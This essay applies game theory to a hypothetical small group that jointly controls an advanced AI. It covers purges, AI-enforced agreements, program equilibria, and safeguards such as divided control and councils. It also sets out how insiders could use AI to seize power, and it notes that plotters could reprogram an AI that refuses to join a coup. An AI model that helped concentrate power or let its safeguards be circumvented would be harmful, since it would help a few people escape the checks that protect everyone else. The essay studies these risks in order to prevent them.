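In the theory, a group's power is the sum of its members' weights, as if each brought their own soldiers. But suppose agencies will not act on the AI's instructions without B's signature, and B's signature achieves nothing without C's AI. B and C depend on each other, so neither could govern after removing the other. They would be a stable pair, contrary to the general rule about pairs, and could expel A without either having to worry about being next.

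Something similar happens with the losses that fighting causes. The prospect of heavy losses protects everyone when they would be equally heavy in every purge. But if the first purge would be easy because it comes as a surprise, and the second would be hard because the survivors are by then on their guard, A has little to fear from helping B. In this theory, the fear of being next keeps the peace only if the second purge would be easy.

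The game also assumes that expelling a member doesn't shrink the prize. If the others couldn't maintain the AI without C, B might prefer a third of a large prize to all of a small one. People have long kept allies because they needed their work, but this reason weakens as AI takes over that work.

Egorov and Sonin's version also assumes that a victim's power passes to the survivors in proportion to the weights they already have, which leaves the balance among them unchanged. A less orderly division could prevent a purge or ruin the members who carried it out. When A, B and C expel D, D's weight of 10 becomes available. If C's people get to D's data centres first and seize more than 6 of it, C will outweigh A and B together. A and B would have to foresee this, and they might decide that it was safer to keep D.

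Finally, expulsion in the game always requires more than half of the group's weight, but a member with poison or a stolen administrator password could remove a colleague without that support. If C could secretly kill A, C would outweigh B without needing a vote. C would gain in the same way from B's death, and B would gain from C's. Only A, the weakest, would gain nothing from killing a colleague, since the survivor would be stronger than A. The theory therefore applies to members who must recruit one another to do harm. Any technology that lets a member act alone removes the need for a partner, who might have refused for fear of being next.

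### Side deals that unravel

The idea that a plot counts only if it would survive further plots is older than this theory. A Nash equilibrium does not rule out several players changing course together, and Moreno and Wooders (1996) trace the attempts to close this gap. Robert Aumann proposed in 1959 that an agreement should withstand every change that would benefit some coalition. No arrangement among A, B and C could meet that standard, because any two of them would gain, for a while, by expelling the third.

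Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston relaxed the test in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (1987). They considered people who can talk freely beforehand but cannot make binding commitments, which is also the position of a ruling group. A coalition's side deal threatens an agreement only if the deal is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition could profitably break it by another self-enforcing deal. An agreement is coalition-proof if no such side deal can upset it. The theory of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin uses nearly the same recursion but adds weights, a threshold, and the removal of the losers.

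The last of these matters because of an objection to the older definition. *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, a paper from the University of Illinois, points out that someone who breaks a side deal can make a new one with a person outside the plot, not only with fellow plotters. This is impossible in the purge game, since the victims have lost all their power by the time the next proposal is made. In real life, some time usually passes between agreeing on a coup and carrying it out, and a plotter can still make a deal with the intended victim during that time.

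Communication between members may not prevent an expulsion. If A, B and C plan to expel D, D can call C and offer almost anything in return for help against A and B. But C knows that D would be the stronger of the two once A and B were gone, and D has no way to make the promise binding, so the offer is worthless. If members are unsure how much power each of them has, the offer has a better chance, because C might think that C and D are evenly matched.

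### If the losers can come back

Fear of being next is the main restraint in the game because the victims cannot retaliate. When losers stay around, other restraints become possible. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) models players who repeatedly divide a dollar. Any winning coalition can impose a division, but nobody leaves. Patient players can then sustain almost any division, including an equal one, as long as the members of each winning coalition together receive at least 1 − δ of the dollar, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, that minimum is ten cents. A coalition that seized the whole dollar once and got nothing afterwards would average the same amount per period after discounting.

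This result no longer holds if a winning coalition can make secret transfers among its members. That coalition then takes the whole dollar in every period, however patient everyone is. The threat of later punishment works by giving at least one member of the coalition a reason to hold back, but the others can secretly compensate that member. In a ruling group, B and C might give each other model access or computing time without A seeing it.

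Egorov and Sonin describe a game in which deposed rulers may return to power. In each period an incumbent fights a challenger, if there is one, and the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution gives the winner a period without a rival, while a loser who is spared becomes the next challenger. The game has one equilibrium in which every winner spares the loser and the same two people alternate in power indefinitely, and another in which every winner executes the loser. The two differ because of reputation. Winners are more afraid to spare a ruler who has executed a predecessor, so such a ruler is more likely to be executed on losing power.

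Losers could sometimes save themselves if they were able to give up their claim for good. Egorov and Sonin note that heirs to a throne can't, because their claim comes from birth, and that predecessors are therefore more likely to be executed in dynastic monarchies than in military dictatorships. An expelled colleague who might have hidden a copy of the AI would be in much the same position as an heir. The possibility of a comeback deters members from expelling one another, but it also makes any expulsion that does occur more dangerous.

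### The same fear can block good changes

In 2012, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended their reasoning from purges to constitutional changes in general. In this version, an arrangement is stable if nobody with the power to change it prefers another arrangement that would itself last. Patient people therefore put up with a poor arrangement if every better one would eventually lead to something worse.

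Egorov and Sonin illustrate this with an autocrat who could share some power with the middle class. The middle class would invest more once it felt secure, which would make both sides better off, but it would then use its new power to bring in full democracy. As an invented example, say the autocrat gets 5 a year by ruling alone, 8 from limited sharing and 2 under democracy. If sharing lasts one year before democracy follows, it is worthwhile for the autocrat only when 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ) is more than 5/(1 − δ), which requires the discount factor δ to be below one half. A patient autocrat therefore refuses the reform, even though both sides would gain if it stopped at limited sharing.

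A stable group of three has a similar reason to turn away a fourth person, however useful, because adding anyone would make the group unstable under majority rule. The patience that keeps members from expelling one another also makes them wary of sharing power more widely.

### Evidence from existing autocracies

Egorov and Sonin think the theory fits the evidence on some modern autocracies fairly well. They cite a 2015 study by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, which found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion to their size. Newson and Trebbi (2018), who examined elites in Sub-Saharan Africa and China, also rejected the common picture of a winner-take-all contest.

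This is decent evidence that ruling groups don't always shrink to one person, but weaker evidence that fear of being next is what stops them. A leader might include a large ethnic group simply because its members could otherwise rebel, and a cabinet can't expel a bloc of several million people overnight. Three people with passwords to the same AI would not have that many people behind them.

Insiders do, however, attack their rulers. Egorov and Sonin report Milan Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The theory that mutual fear restrains insiders also predicts some coups, such as A, B and C's removal of D, so this figure alone doesn't refute it. Distinguishing the theory from Tullock's account would require checking whether the plotters later expelled one another.

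## The view that AI can make the members' promises binding

The fear of being overthrown next can stop protecting a group overnight if one member dies. Unbreakable promises would not have this weakness, but the members have no court to enforce them. Supporters of a third view think that AI could enforce them instead. Unlike a person, who can have a change of mind after making a promise, a program keeps following its code, which others can read before they rely on it.

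### Promises written as programs

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other players' programs and then chooses the player's action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count the weights of an AI model, a company's bylaws or a government's constitution as programs, as long as the other players can see how they work.

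In the gunslingers' game, each player gets $50 if both wait and $30 if both strike. If only one strikes, that player gets $60 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both hand in the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, strike." The texts match, so both wait and get $50. A player who hands in anything else will face a strike and get at most $30. Neither can gain by changing programs on their own, so peace is now an equilibrium, even though the two meet only once and nobody enforces anything afterwards.

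As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz proved that programs can also sustain any other payoffs the players could produce by acting independently, provided that each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. For a gunslinger that minimum is $30. One program could therefore wait every time while the other struck 40 per cent of the time, giving the players average payoffs of $30 and $54, respectively. The first player would gain nothing by refusing this arrangement, because the other program would then always strike.

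Binding programs therefore make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it or make it fair. Two programs that always strike are also in equilibrium. The theorem covers only one player changing programs at a time, so it doesn't rule out A and B switching together to programs aimed at C.

### Programs that do not have to match

Requiring identical text makes the peace fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, they attack each other. A's and C's engineers would have to agree on every character, and a routine security update to one copy could start a war.

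One fix is to replace the comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. In the gunslingers' case, each program waits if it finds a proof that the other will wait, and strikes if it doesn't. Nobody can exploit such a program, because there is no valid proof that an attacker will wait.

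When two of these programs meet, both wait, even though each seems to need the other to go first. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs wait". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and wait, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this much from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs find the proof and wait.

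The programs in the 2014 paper could not run on a real computer. Critch's version can, and it cooperates if it is allowed to search through long enough proofs. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified results of this kind with Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. But an enforcing AI would probably be a large neural network, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove anything about what such a program will do.

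Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, offered a simpler repair that uses simulation instead of proof. The program waits with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other for ever without the 5 per cent chance of waiting, which ends the chain after 19 simulations on average. Each earlier program in the chain copies the last one's choice to wait, so both players wait. Someone who always strikes will find this program waiting 5 per cent of the time and make $31.50 on average, much less than the $50 from peace.

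The method stops working with a third player. If A's program simulates both B's and C's, and each of those simulates two more, every simulation starts 1.9 others on average and the process may never end. Simulating one colleague at random doesn't always help. A's program might detect an attack by B but not whether B started the fight or was punishing C for an earlier attack, so it couldn't determine whom to punish.

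Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds of an imaginary history they simulate, and each simulated program starts from an earlier round, so the simulations have to end. A's program can check the simulated rounds for who attacked first. Repetition could not keep the peace between the gunslingers because a dead victim cannot retaliate, but these programs simulate the repeated rounds before anyone has fired.

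Members would rarely see one another's programs in full. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that receive only a probability estimate of which program the opponent has submitted. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and it also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs gradually replaced unsuccessful ones. Current AI can also do this sort of reasoning. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85 per cent on a test of understanding the code in such games.

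### An AI that holds the weapons

In program equilibrium, the program a player submits determines what the player does. In practice, C could publish a peaceful program and then order an attack by telephone. To prevent this, the members would have to give their programs control of the weapons and give up their own ability to use them.

Lukas Finnveden suggested in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that AI could make promises binding. If developers could reliably give an AI the goals they intended, they could build one to carry out certain commitments and then give it control. Both steps are necessary, because an AI that was built to carry out an agreement but had no control could only give advice.

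The agreement might give A, B and C each a fixed share of the computing power, require all three to sign any military order, and forbid the arrest of a member. Their engineers would train the enforcing AI on these terms, and all three members would test it. A would then give the AI control of the machines, and C would give it the access keys to the data centres. If B and C ordered the machines to arrest A, the machines would refuse, and if they sent their bodyguards instead, the machines would stop them. An AI that could only refuse orders would not prevent plotters from using other means.

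Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, discussed a similar arrangement for democracies in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He wanted rival factions to jointly audit the rules governing AI police and soldiers, and a large supermajority to approve them. He noted that in several Latin American crises, the president and the congress each claimed authority, and the army chose between them. Designers of an AI army would have to settle such cases in advance. Shulman also pointed out that an AI's refusal to join a coup is useless if the plotters can reprogram it. An enforcing AI would therefore have to protect its rules from everyone, including the people who wrote them.

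Researchers have proposed two main designs for enforcing agreements between states. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describe "treaty bots", third-party systems that would enforce an agreement between two countries. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) goes further and describes an impartial army that the United States and China would build together and place under AI control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) An enforcer that strong has always been too dangerous to create, since whoever captured it would rule everyone else. Forethought thinks an AI designed by both sides might be much harder to capture, though that depends on whether the two sides could verify what they had built.

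In the other design, each side keeps its own forces but puts them under an AI that will punish a breach. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, meant to launch nuclear missiles even after an attack had killed the leadership, was a crude forerunner. An AI could answer a small breach with a small penalty, and could even damage its own side's assets if that side broke the agreement. Such a system would let A retaliate after death, but it would deter C only if C knew about it and could not disable it first.

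### Lie detectors and arbitrators

Finnveden's other suggestion, reliable lie detection, would bind people without controlling any weapons. Someone who sincerely meant to keep a promise could prove it, and C could show under questioning that there was no hidden way into the AI. This would help with both of the causes of fighting that Fearon describes, private information and the inability to make believable promises.

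A lie detector can reveal only what people intend when they are tested. C might honestly pass in March and begin plotting in June. Weekly tests would leave less time for a plot, and a member who suddenly refused one would alarm the others, but a plot that took two days could still fit between tests. The members would also have to trust the detector, which C's company might well have built.

Members may disagree about whether anyone has broken the agreement. If A keeps the troops in barracks during a riot, B may accuse A of blackmail, even if A says it was only prudent. Forethought suggests that parties to a deal could agree on a future AI model as arbitrator, from a developer they both roughly trust. They would settle the wording of the question in advance and require the model to pass tests of fairness. The model would have no personal ties to them, and they might find its biases easier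 to inspect than a human judge's. But it would have no power to enforce its verdict, so a ruling group would still need something else to do that.

### States and members of one group

Forethought focuses on the United States and China but says the same reasoning could apply to individuals. Some of the devices would suit a ruling group better than a state. Lie detectors could test all three members of a group, for example, whereas a state has no single mind to test. Building a joint army would be an enormous step for two great powers, but A, B and C already share an AI and might only have to change whose orders it follows. If the AI already runs their armed forces and finances, making it the enforcer would also require less additional trust than it would for a government that still relied on people.

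Other differences between states and group members make the problem harder. Unlike a nuclear power, an expelled member can seldom strike back. A member who wanted to cheat might need only a hidden password, rather than the hidden data centre a state might need. An agreement between members also has to cover what happens when one of them dies, whereas states outlive their leaders.

An enforcing AI could handle a member's death better than mutual fear can. The agreement could require the AI to hold A's power in trust until a successor took over, so that A's death would not leave C strong enough to remove B. C would then gain nothing by killing A.

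### Why the members should settle early

This matters only if the members want an agreement. Suppose that without one, A, B and C each have a one-third chance of ending up in sole control, and that each values a share s of the total at √s. Half of the total is then worth about 0.71 to a member and all of it is worth 1, so the second half adds much less than the first. Economists call such people risk-averse because they prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average.

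A one-third chance of everything is worth 1/3. A guaranteed share s is worth √s, so a share of 1/9 is worth just as much. Each member will therefore accept any guaranteed share above one ninth. Together these minimum shares take up one third of the total, leaving two thirds for the members to divide however they like.

In general, a member with a probability p of winning will accept a share of p², and the surplus is

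1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²).

| Chances of sole control | Least the leader will accept | Least each of the others will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.0225 | 0.465 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.185 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The surplus shrinks as one member's chance of winning rises, slowly at first and then quickly. Once that chance reaches 90 per cent, the member will insist on a share of at least 81 per cent. An equal split becomes impossible much earlier, when the chance passes 58 per cent, because the member would then rather gamble than take a third. A member who is certain to win has no reason to share anything, unless they would lose something by fighting.

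Waiting can leave members worse off even if they still expect to reach a deal later. Suppose three members know that by next year one of them will have a 0.9 chance of winning, and that each is equally likely to be that member. If they wait and then divide the surplus equally, the leader will get about 87 per cent and the others about 6 per cent each. To a member who doesn't yet know who the leader will be, this prospect is worth no more than a guaranteed 23 per cent, whereas an equal split today would give each of them 33 per cent.

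Forethought proves a more general version of this for two powers. Rational parties can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have allowed for that. The odds may still move, and the surplus shrinks more if they become more lopsided than it grows if they become more even, so it shrinks on average whatever the starting odds. A party that is already ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker party can offer it a larger share to settle now, and both will gain.

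In Forethought's own example, the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser is left with one. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, either would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and to 879 at 99 per cent. These parties are more risk-averse than A, B and C, and both would accept an equal split even when one had a 92 per cent chance of winning.

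The argument therefore depends heavily on how much the members dislike risk. If a member valued each extra share equally, a one-third chance of everything would be worth the same as a guaranteed third, and an agreement would create no surplus at any odds, apart from saving what a fight would destroy. Someone who valued a share s at s², so that half of everything was worth only a quarter as much as the whole, would demand 58 per cent to give up a one-third chance, and three such people could never agree because their demands would add up to more than the whole.

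MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parties to prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent to a 20 per cent chance of everything, partly because advanced AI could make even a small share enormous. This is persuasive about wealth, since more of it matters little to someone who already has an enormous amount. It is less persuasive about power, because half the command of an army is not much use to someone who wants to be obeyed. The people who reach a ruling group may also be unusually willing to gamble for power. But losing might mean death, which makes the gamble worse. If losing were worth −0.25 on the scale where everything is worth 1, and A, B and C had equal chances of winning, each would accept a guaranteed share of less than 3 per cent instead of gambling.

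### A winner with no reason to share

The surplus is of little use if the eventual winner can break the agreement. Under an equal split, C has a third. If C later finds a sure way to take everything, keeping the deal means giving up the other two thirds. Forethought concedes that a party in this position would have a strong reason to break its word.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties, which apply equally to C. The first is a power shift, because a penalty that would deter C today may be trivial once C is vastly richer and stronger. The second is what they call a type shift, a change in what the powerful party wants. C may be sincere now and still be tempted when absolute power comes within reach.

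These difficulties rule out most ordinary ways of showing good faith. Patell and Guest explain why C would prove little by destroying some weapons now to show peaceful intentions. An aggressive C would make the same sacrifice, since it would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from lulling A and B until it was too late for them to act. Reputation is not much better, since a C who no longer needed anyone's cooperation could ignore their disapproval.

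Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a third party holds something valuable that its owner will lose by breaking the agreement. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction, where its hosts could seize or destroy them, and use them remotely. A ruling group would have trouble finding a host that C could not overpower, and C might have little left to put at stake. Even if attacking meant that C's entire third would be destroyed, C could still gain the other two thirds, which is twice what C has now. With the square-root values used above, C would need a 71 per cent chance of success to attack, up from 58 per cent without the stake, so escrow would not stop an attack that was certain to work.

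Only removing C's ability to take the rest would stop that attack. Patell and Guest call measures that do this foreclosure guarantees. One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Another is an AI that reliably refuses to help anyone with a conquest, though they stress that nobody yet knows how to build one. The guarantee would also have to cover inventions, because an AI that never attacked anyone might still design a weapon that C could use without it. It would have to cover successors too, so that each AI helped to build the next one only if that one had the same guarantee. In the hardest case, where everyone knows that one side will gain overwhelming power, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult, but perhaps possible with several measures and some technical breakthroughs.

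The best way to deal with a dishonest winner is to prevent anyone from winning. While the outcome is still uncertain, an early agreement should transfer enough force to the enforcing AI that nobody can take the rest later, rather than rely on the future winner's promise to share.

The members would not have to give up all their weight. Suppose A, B and C, with weights of 3, 4 and 5, each transfer the same fraction x to the AI. The strongest pair, B and C, then has 9(1 − x). If they attack A, the AI will defend A, and together the AI and A will have 12x + 3(1 − x). The defenders are stronger once x is more than one third, but the AI alone is stronger than all three members combined only when x is more than one half. This is only as accurate as adding up weights, but it suggests that an AI with between one third and one half of the total weight could protect any one member from the other two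 without being able to overpower the whole group.

Until the members have transferred a third of their power to the enforcer, B and C can still expel A. They could make the transfer in small, simultaneous steps, so that nobody is exposed for long by going first. Forethought proposes something similar for states, which would grow in proportion and punish small violations before they became large. This works only if both sides can see each other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The members must also transfer a share of any power they gain after the agreement. If C's factories later double C's power and none of the increase goes to the enforcer, A's protection will gradually disappear.

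An agreement also doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose a member gets a third if the agreement holds and nothing if it collapses. Starting from even odds, the member will accept it if it has at least a 58 per cent chance of holding. Patell and Guest similarly argue that partial reassurance may be enough when rivals are unsure whether one side will ever gain a decisive advantage, or would abuse it. But the weaker an agreement is, the more each member will want to keep some private means of defence, which the others may see as preparation to attack.

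### Deciding too soon

Making an agreement unbreakable also makes its mistakes impossible to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that commitments made with AI could last indefinitely, even if all the parties came to regret them. An early deal is especially likely to contain mistakes because the members have to sign it before they know what they are dividing.

Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret. Someone whose house never burns down may wish they had not bought insurance, even though buying it was sensible. The worse kind comes from discovering that the original reasoning was bad. In the 1990s, for example, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. B might likewise trade away a claim to computing power for control of the courts, and find a few years later that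 the courts no longer mattered.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. The parties could limit how much of their future resources they commit, set an expiry date, or let a later and wiser AI cancel terms that were clearly unreasonable when the parties agreed to them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

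Each of these safeguards makes the agreement less binding. As an expiry date approaches, the members have a reason to race for the strongest position in the next negotiation, and whoever is ahead can demand better terms. A future winner can exploit a cancellation clause, for example by persuading the AI that the equal split was a mistake. If amendments need only a majority, B and C can vote to remove A's protection. Requiring everyone's consent keeps A safe but lets any member block a correction that the other two badly need.

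A reasonable compromise would be to make the ban on expelling members very hard to change and leave most other terms open to revision. The members can understand that ban before they know how rich or powerful AI will make them, but they know much less about what a fixed share of the AI's output will be worth or how they will want to use that share. They would still have some reasons to fight, since C could use later revisions to exclude A from every decision without expelling A.

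Forethought's general case for early deals is that they benefit everyone who signs them and hurt nobody else. But an agreement among A, B and C could easily hurt people outside it, because removing the danger of a split might allow the three to rule everyone else for much longer.

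## The view that divided control works better than promises

To stop its manager from emptying the vault, a bank can give the manager one of two keys and someone else the other. People who think divided control works better than promises would treat a ruling group in much the same way. If members B and C cannot give the machines an order without member A, A is safe from those machines whatever B and C have promised and however much the three come to dislike one another.

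An enforcing AI would also protect A, but only by holding power over all three members, who would then have to trust it. Divided control leaves the power with the members. It requires a real split and a decision about how many members it takes to act. That decision isn't obvious, because a stricter rule can make a member less safe.

### Safeguards against the people in charge

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes safeguards to protect a democracy from its own leaders. Several would also protect leaders from one another, because the report treats senior insiders as the main danger.

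One recommendation is that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An army could keep its chain of command, with junior officers each controlling a few machines, so that a general could move a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large force could act as one but take orders only when several people approve. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. A, B and C would probably have to use joint approval, because a chain of command needs the human officers whom the machines have replaced.

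The report also recommends having several suppliers of military AI. If three companies each build a third of the robots, a company that secretly makes its own robots loyal to itself controls only a third of the force. But this achieves little if all three companies design their robots with the same AI, so Forethought recommends that different AI projects supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. A, B and C would find this hard to do, because their AI is far ahead of everyone else's. When one project has a large lead, nobody outside it can check its work properly, and the AI that checks it from inside may share the fault it is looking for. The three might have to keep a rival developer in business for their own safety.

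The report's security rules would bind an AI project's executives as well as its staff. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and anyone who used a model without safeguards would need permission from more than one person and would leave a record. In the story of the company chief who took over quietly, a few submissive employees supplied the permissions he lacked. A second signature from one of C's subordinates would do little to protect A from C. A would want at least one of the people whose permission is required to be loyal to A, or at least independent of C.

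Finally, Forethought wants developers to share powerful capabilities beyond the leadership. Auditors, employees from several teams and legislators from different parties would get the same access to AI strategy advice as the executives and the head of state. Some capabilities, such as weapons design, are too dangerous to share so widely, but several government bodies should still oversee their use. Forethought considers access by a single actor the most dangerous arrangement. Even banning a capability for everyone is risky if one person can get around the ban, because that person becomes its only user.

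Sharing would help A, who could get advice as good as C's. But an outsider who can watch C can usually watch the whole group, so this safeguard has a serious drawback for a ruling group that wants to keep its power from the public.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but still expects them to help, partly because some can't be undone without others' consent. A government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, for example. Leaders also have less excuse to remove safeguards that impose little burden. Forethought also expects the measures to help because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This seems plausible for a small group of ambitious people who have not yet decided to betray anyone, but the deterrent gives no protection against a member who has.

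### Supporters who can depose their leader

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) shows why even a leader who is already the strongest member may want such limits.

In his model, a ruler collects the income of an island until a challenger defeats him in battle. The ruler needs captains to fight for him, so he promises to pay them afterwards. Once the battle is won, he doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep the money.

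In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year (taking the model's unit of time to be a year). A challenger arrives every five years on average, the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, and each battle costs a captain 5. If the ruler and his challengers each have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning. A captain then needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays his captains 75 in total and keeps 15.

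Challengers arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, and half of them win against a ruler who pays his captains, so he loses power at a rate of 0.1 a year. With a discount rate of 0.05, his income of 15 a year is worth 15/(0.1 + 0.05) = 100. A ruler who pays nobody keeps all 90 a year but loses to the next challenger, so his income is worth 90/(0.2 + 0.05) = 360. If the only penalty for cheating is that the captains will not fight next time, he will cheat. The captains foresee this, so they never fight for him.

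Now suppose that the captains meet regularly and will depose the ruler at once if he cheats any of them. Cheating is then worth nothing to him and paying is worth 100, so he pays, and the captains can believe that he will. He is better off because he has given the captains the power to remove him.

Myerson calls such a gathering a court. A weak court can only withhold its support when the next challenger comes, whereas a strong court brings the ruler down immediately. In the example, a ruler whose captains never talk to one another cannot recruit anybody once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong one.

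A court works because everyone in it learns of a wrong done to any one captain. The others can take even an unexplained absence as a warning. A captain also has no reason to complain falsely, because destroying the court's confidence in the ruler would end that captain's own pay.

A strong court would help A and B, but AI makes it harder to keep one. Myerson points out that courtiers have to control whom the ruler recruits, because a ruler who could freely hire new supporters would have no reason to reward the old ones. C can use any number of machines to do the work of supporters, and those machines would not belong to the court. A and B would therefore need a say in every large deployment, including those that look like routine purchases.

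A weak court also depends on outside enemies. If a challenger came only once in a thousand years, the weak-court limit in the example would fall from 16 captains to about two. A group whose AI has no rival might be in a similar position. Its members could then rely only on their own ability to depose a leader, which means C's machines would have to stop working for C when A and B withdrew their consent.

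In the model, supporters who share the income equally instead of serving one ruler prefer a smaller group, because each new partner takes a full share of the income from the others. In the example, such an oligarchy has 18 members, while a single ruler with a strong court has 30 captains. If challengers come less than once every twenty years, the oligarchs always want a group smaller than the one they expect their rivals to have, and the equilibrium size falls to zero. This result covers how many partners people choose before a fight, not later expulsions, but the motive for having fewer partners would presumably remain.

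Myerson admits that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers after spreading enough suspicion to stop anyone from coordinating against them. He regards such tyrants as exceptions, because supporters who saw what was coming would never have helped them to power. It is unclear how much this should reassure A and B. The argument shows that far-sighted supporters would insist on a court, but Stalin's supporters had known him for years and evidently weren't far-sighted enough.

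### Councils that let allies see what is going on

A court can punish only the cheating it notices. Suppose that C runs the data centres and owes A and B a third each of the AI's earnings. Earnings are normally 90 a month but fall to 60 in one month out of five. In one of every ten good months, C reports 60 and keeps the difference. A and B then receive 20 each instead of 30, the same as in a bad month.

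Genuine bad months make up 20 per cent of all months, and false ones make up 8 per cent. When A and B receive 20, the chance that C has cheated them is 8/28, or about 29 per cent. If they rebel every time, they will usually punish an honest partner, but if they never rebel, C can cheat in every good month.

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils serve this purpose in a dictatorship. Secrecy makes it hard for allies to tell whether the dictator is keeping to the bargain, and meeting regularly in these institutions helps them find out. A and B could use a council in which C has to show them the accounts and the usage logs. They would then know which months were bad, and C would be aware that they knew.

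But Boix and Svolik add that power-sharing succeeds only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. With weights of 3, 4 and 5, A and B together have 7 out of 12, which is more than half, so they can remove C. If machines replace A's soldiers and A's weight falls to 1, A and B have 5 out of 10, which is not more than half. The council would still show them exactly how much C was stealing, but they could no longer remove C.

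Meng, in *Accessing the State*, likewise argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state. Such access strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. By this test, a committee seat that comes with a vote but no keys, machines or independent information does little to constrain a leader. The fictional Oversight Committee that voted on what the company chief's AI should do had seats of this kind.

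However, real access that lets A punish C for breaking the agreement may also let A attack C when C has kept it. C therefore has a reason to resist sharing control even if C is honest. The history of coups suggests that this worry is realistic.

### What rival armies have done for rulers

Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing their armed forces. They set up presidential guards, militarised police and other units outside the army's command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied whether it works, using data from many countries and sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but they are no less frequent, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

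The reason may be that some soldiers resent the new force and attempt a coup even though coups have become harder to carry out, as De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions*, a summary of her book on 110 countries over fifty years. An attempt is also more likely to grow into a civil war when a country has several security forces. De Bruin concludes that counterbalancing may in the end make a regime less secure.

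The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of security force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, the book's data show a higher risk in the year after a ruler creates a popular militia or an intelligence service, but no statistically significant change after the creation of a presidential guard or a militarised police force. That is some encouragement, but it doesn't prove that presidential guards and militarised police are safe to create. Rulers who already expect a coup also have more reason to set up a new force, so part of the increase could come from the danger that prompted them to act.

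De Bruin finds that counterbalancing a military with rival forces helps defeat coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. The robots in an AI army have no careers or privileges to defend, so three fleets from three suppliers would resist a coup only if their developers had built them to resist it, not merely to stay out of it.

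Her evidence is about rulers and their armies, and three people who control one AI are a much smaller and more unusual case. Still, her evidence suggests the most dangerous time may be when the group introduces the safeguard, because a member who expects the new keys to limit their freedom of action has a reason to seize power before they arrive.

### How a stricter rule can break a group

If each member controls some of the machines, no member can win alone, but two members can still combine theirs against a third. To prevent that, the members could give up separate control and build the machines to obey only joint orders. They would then have to decide how many members must agree.

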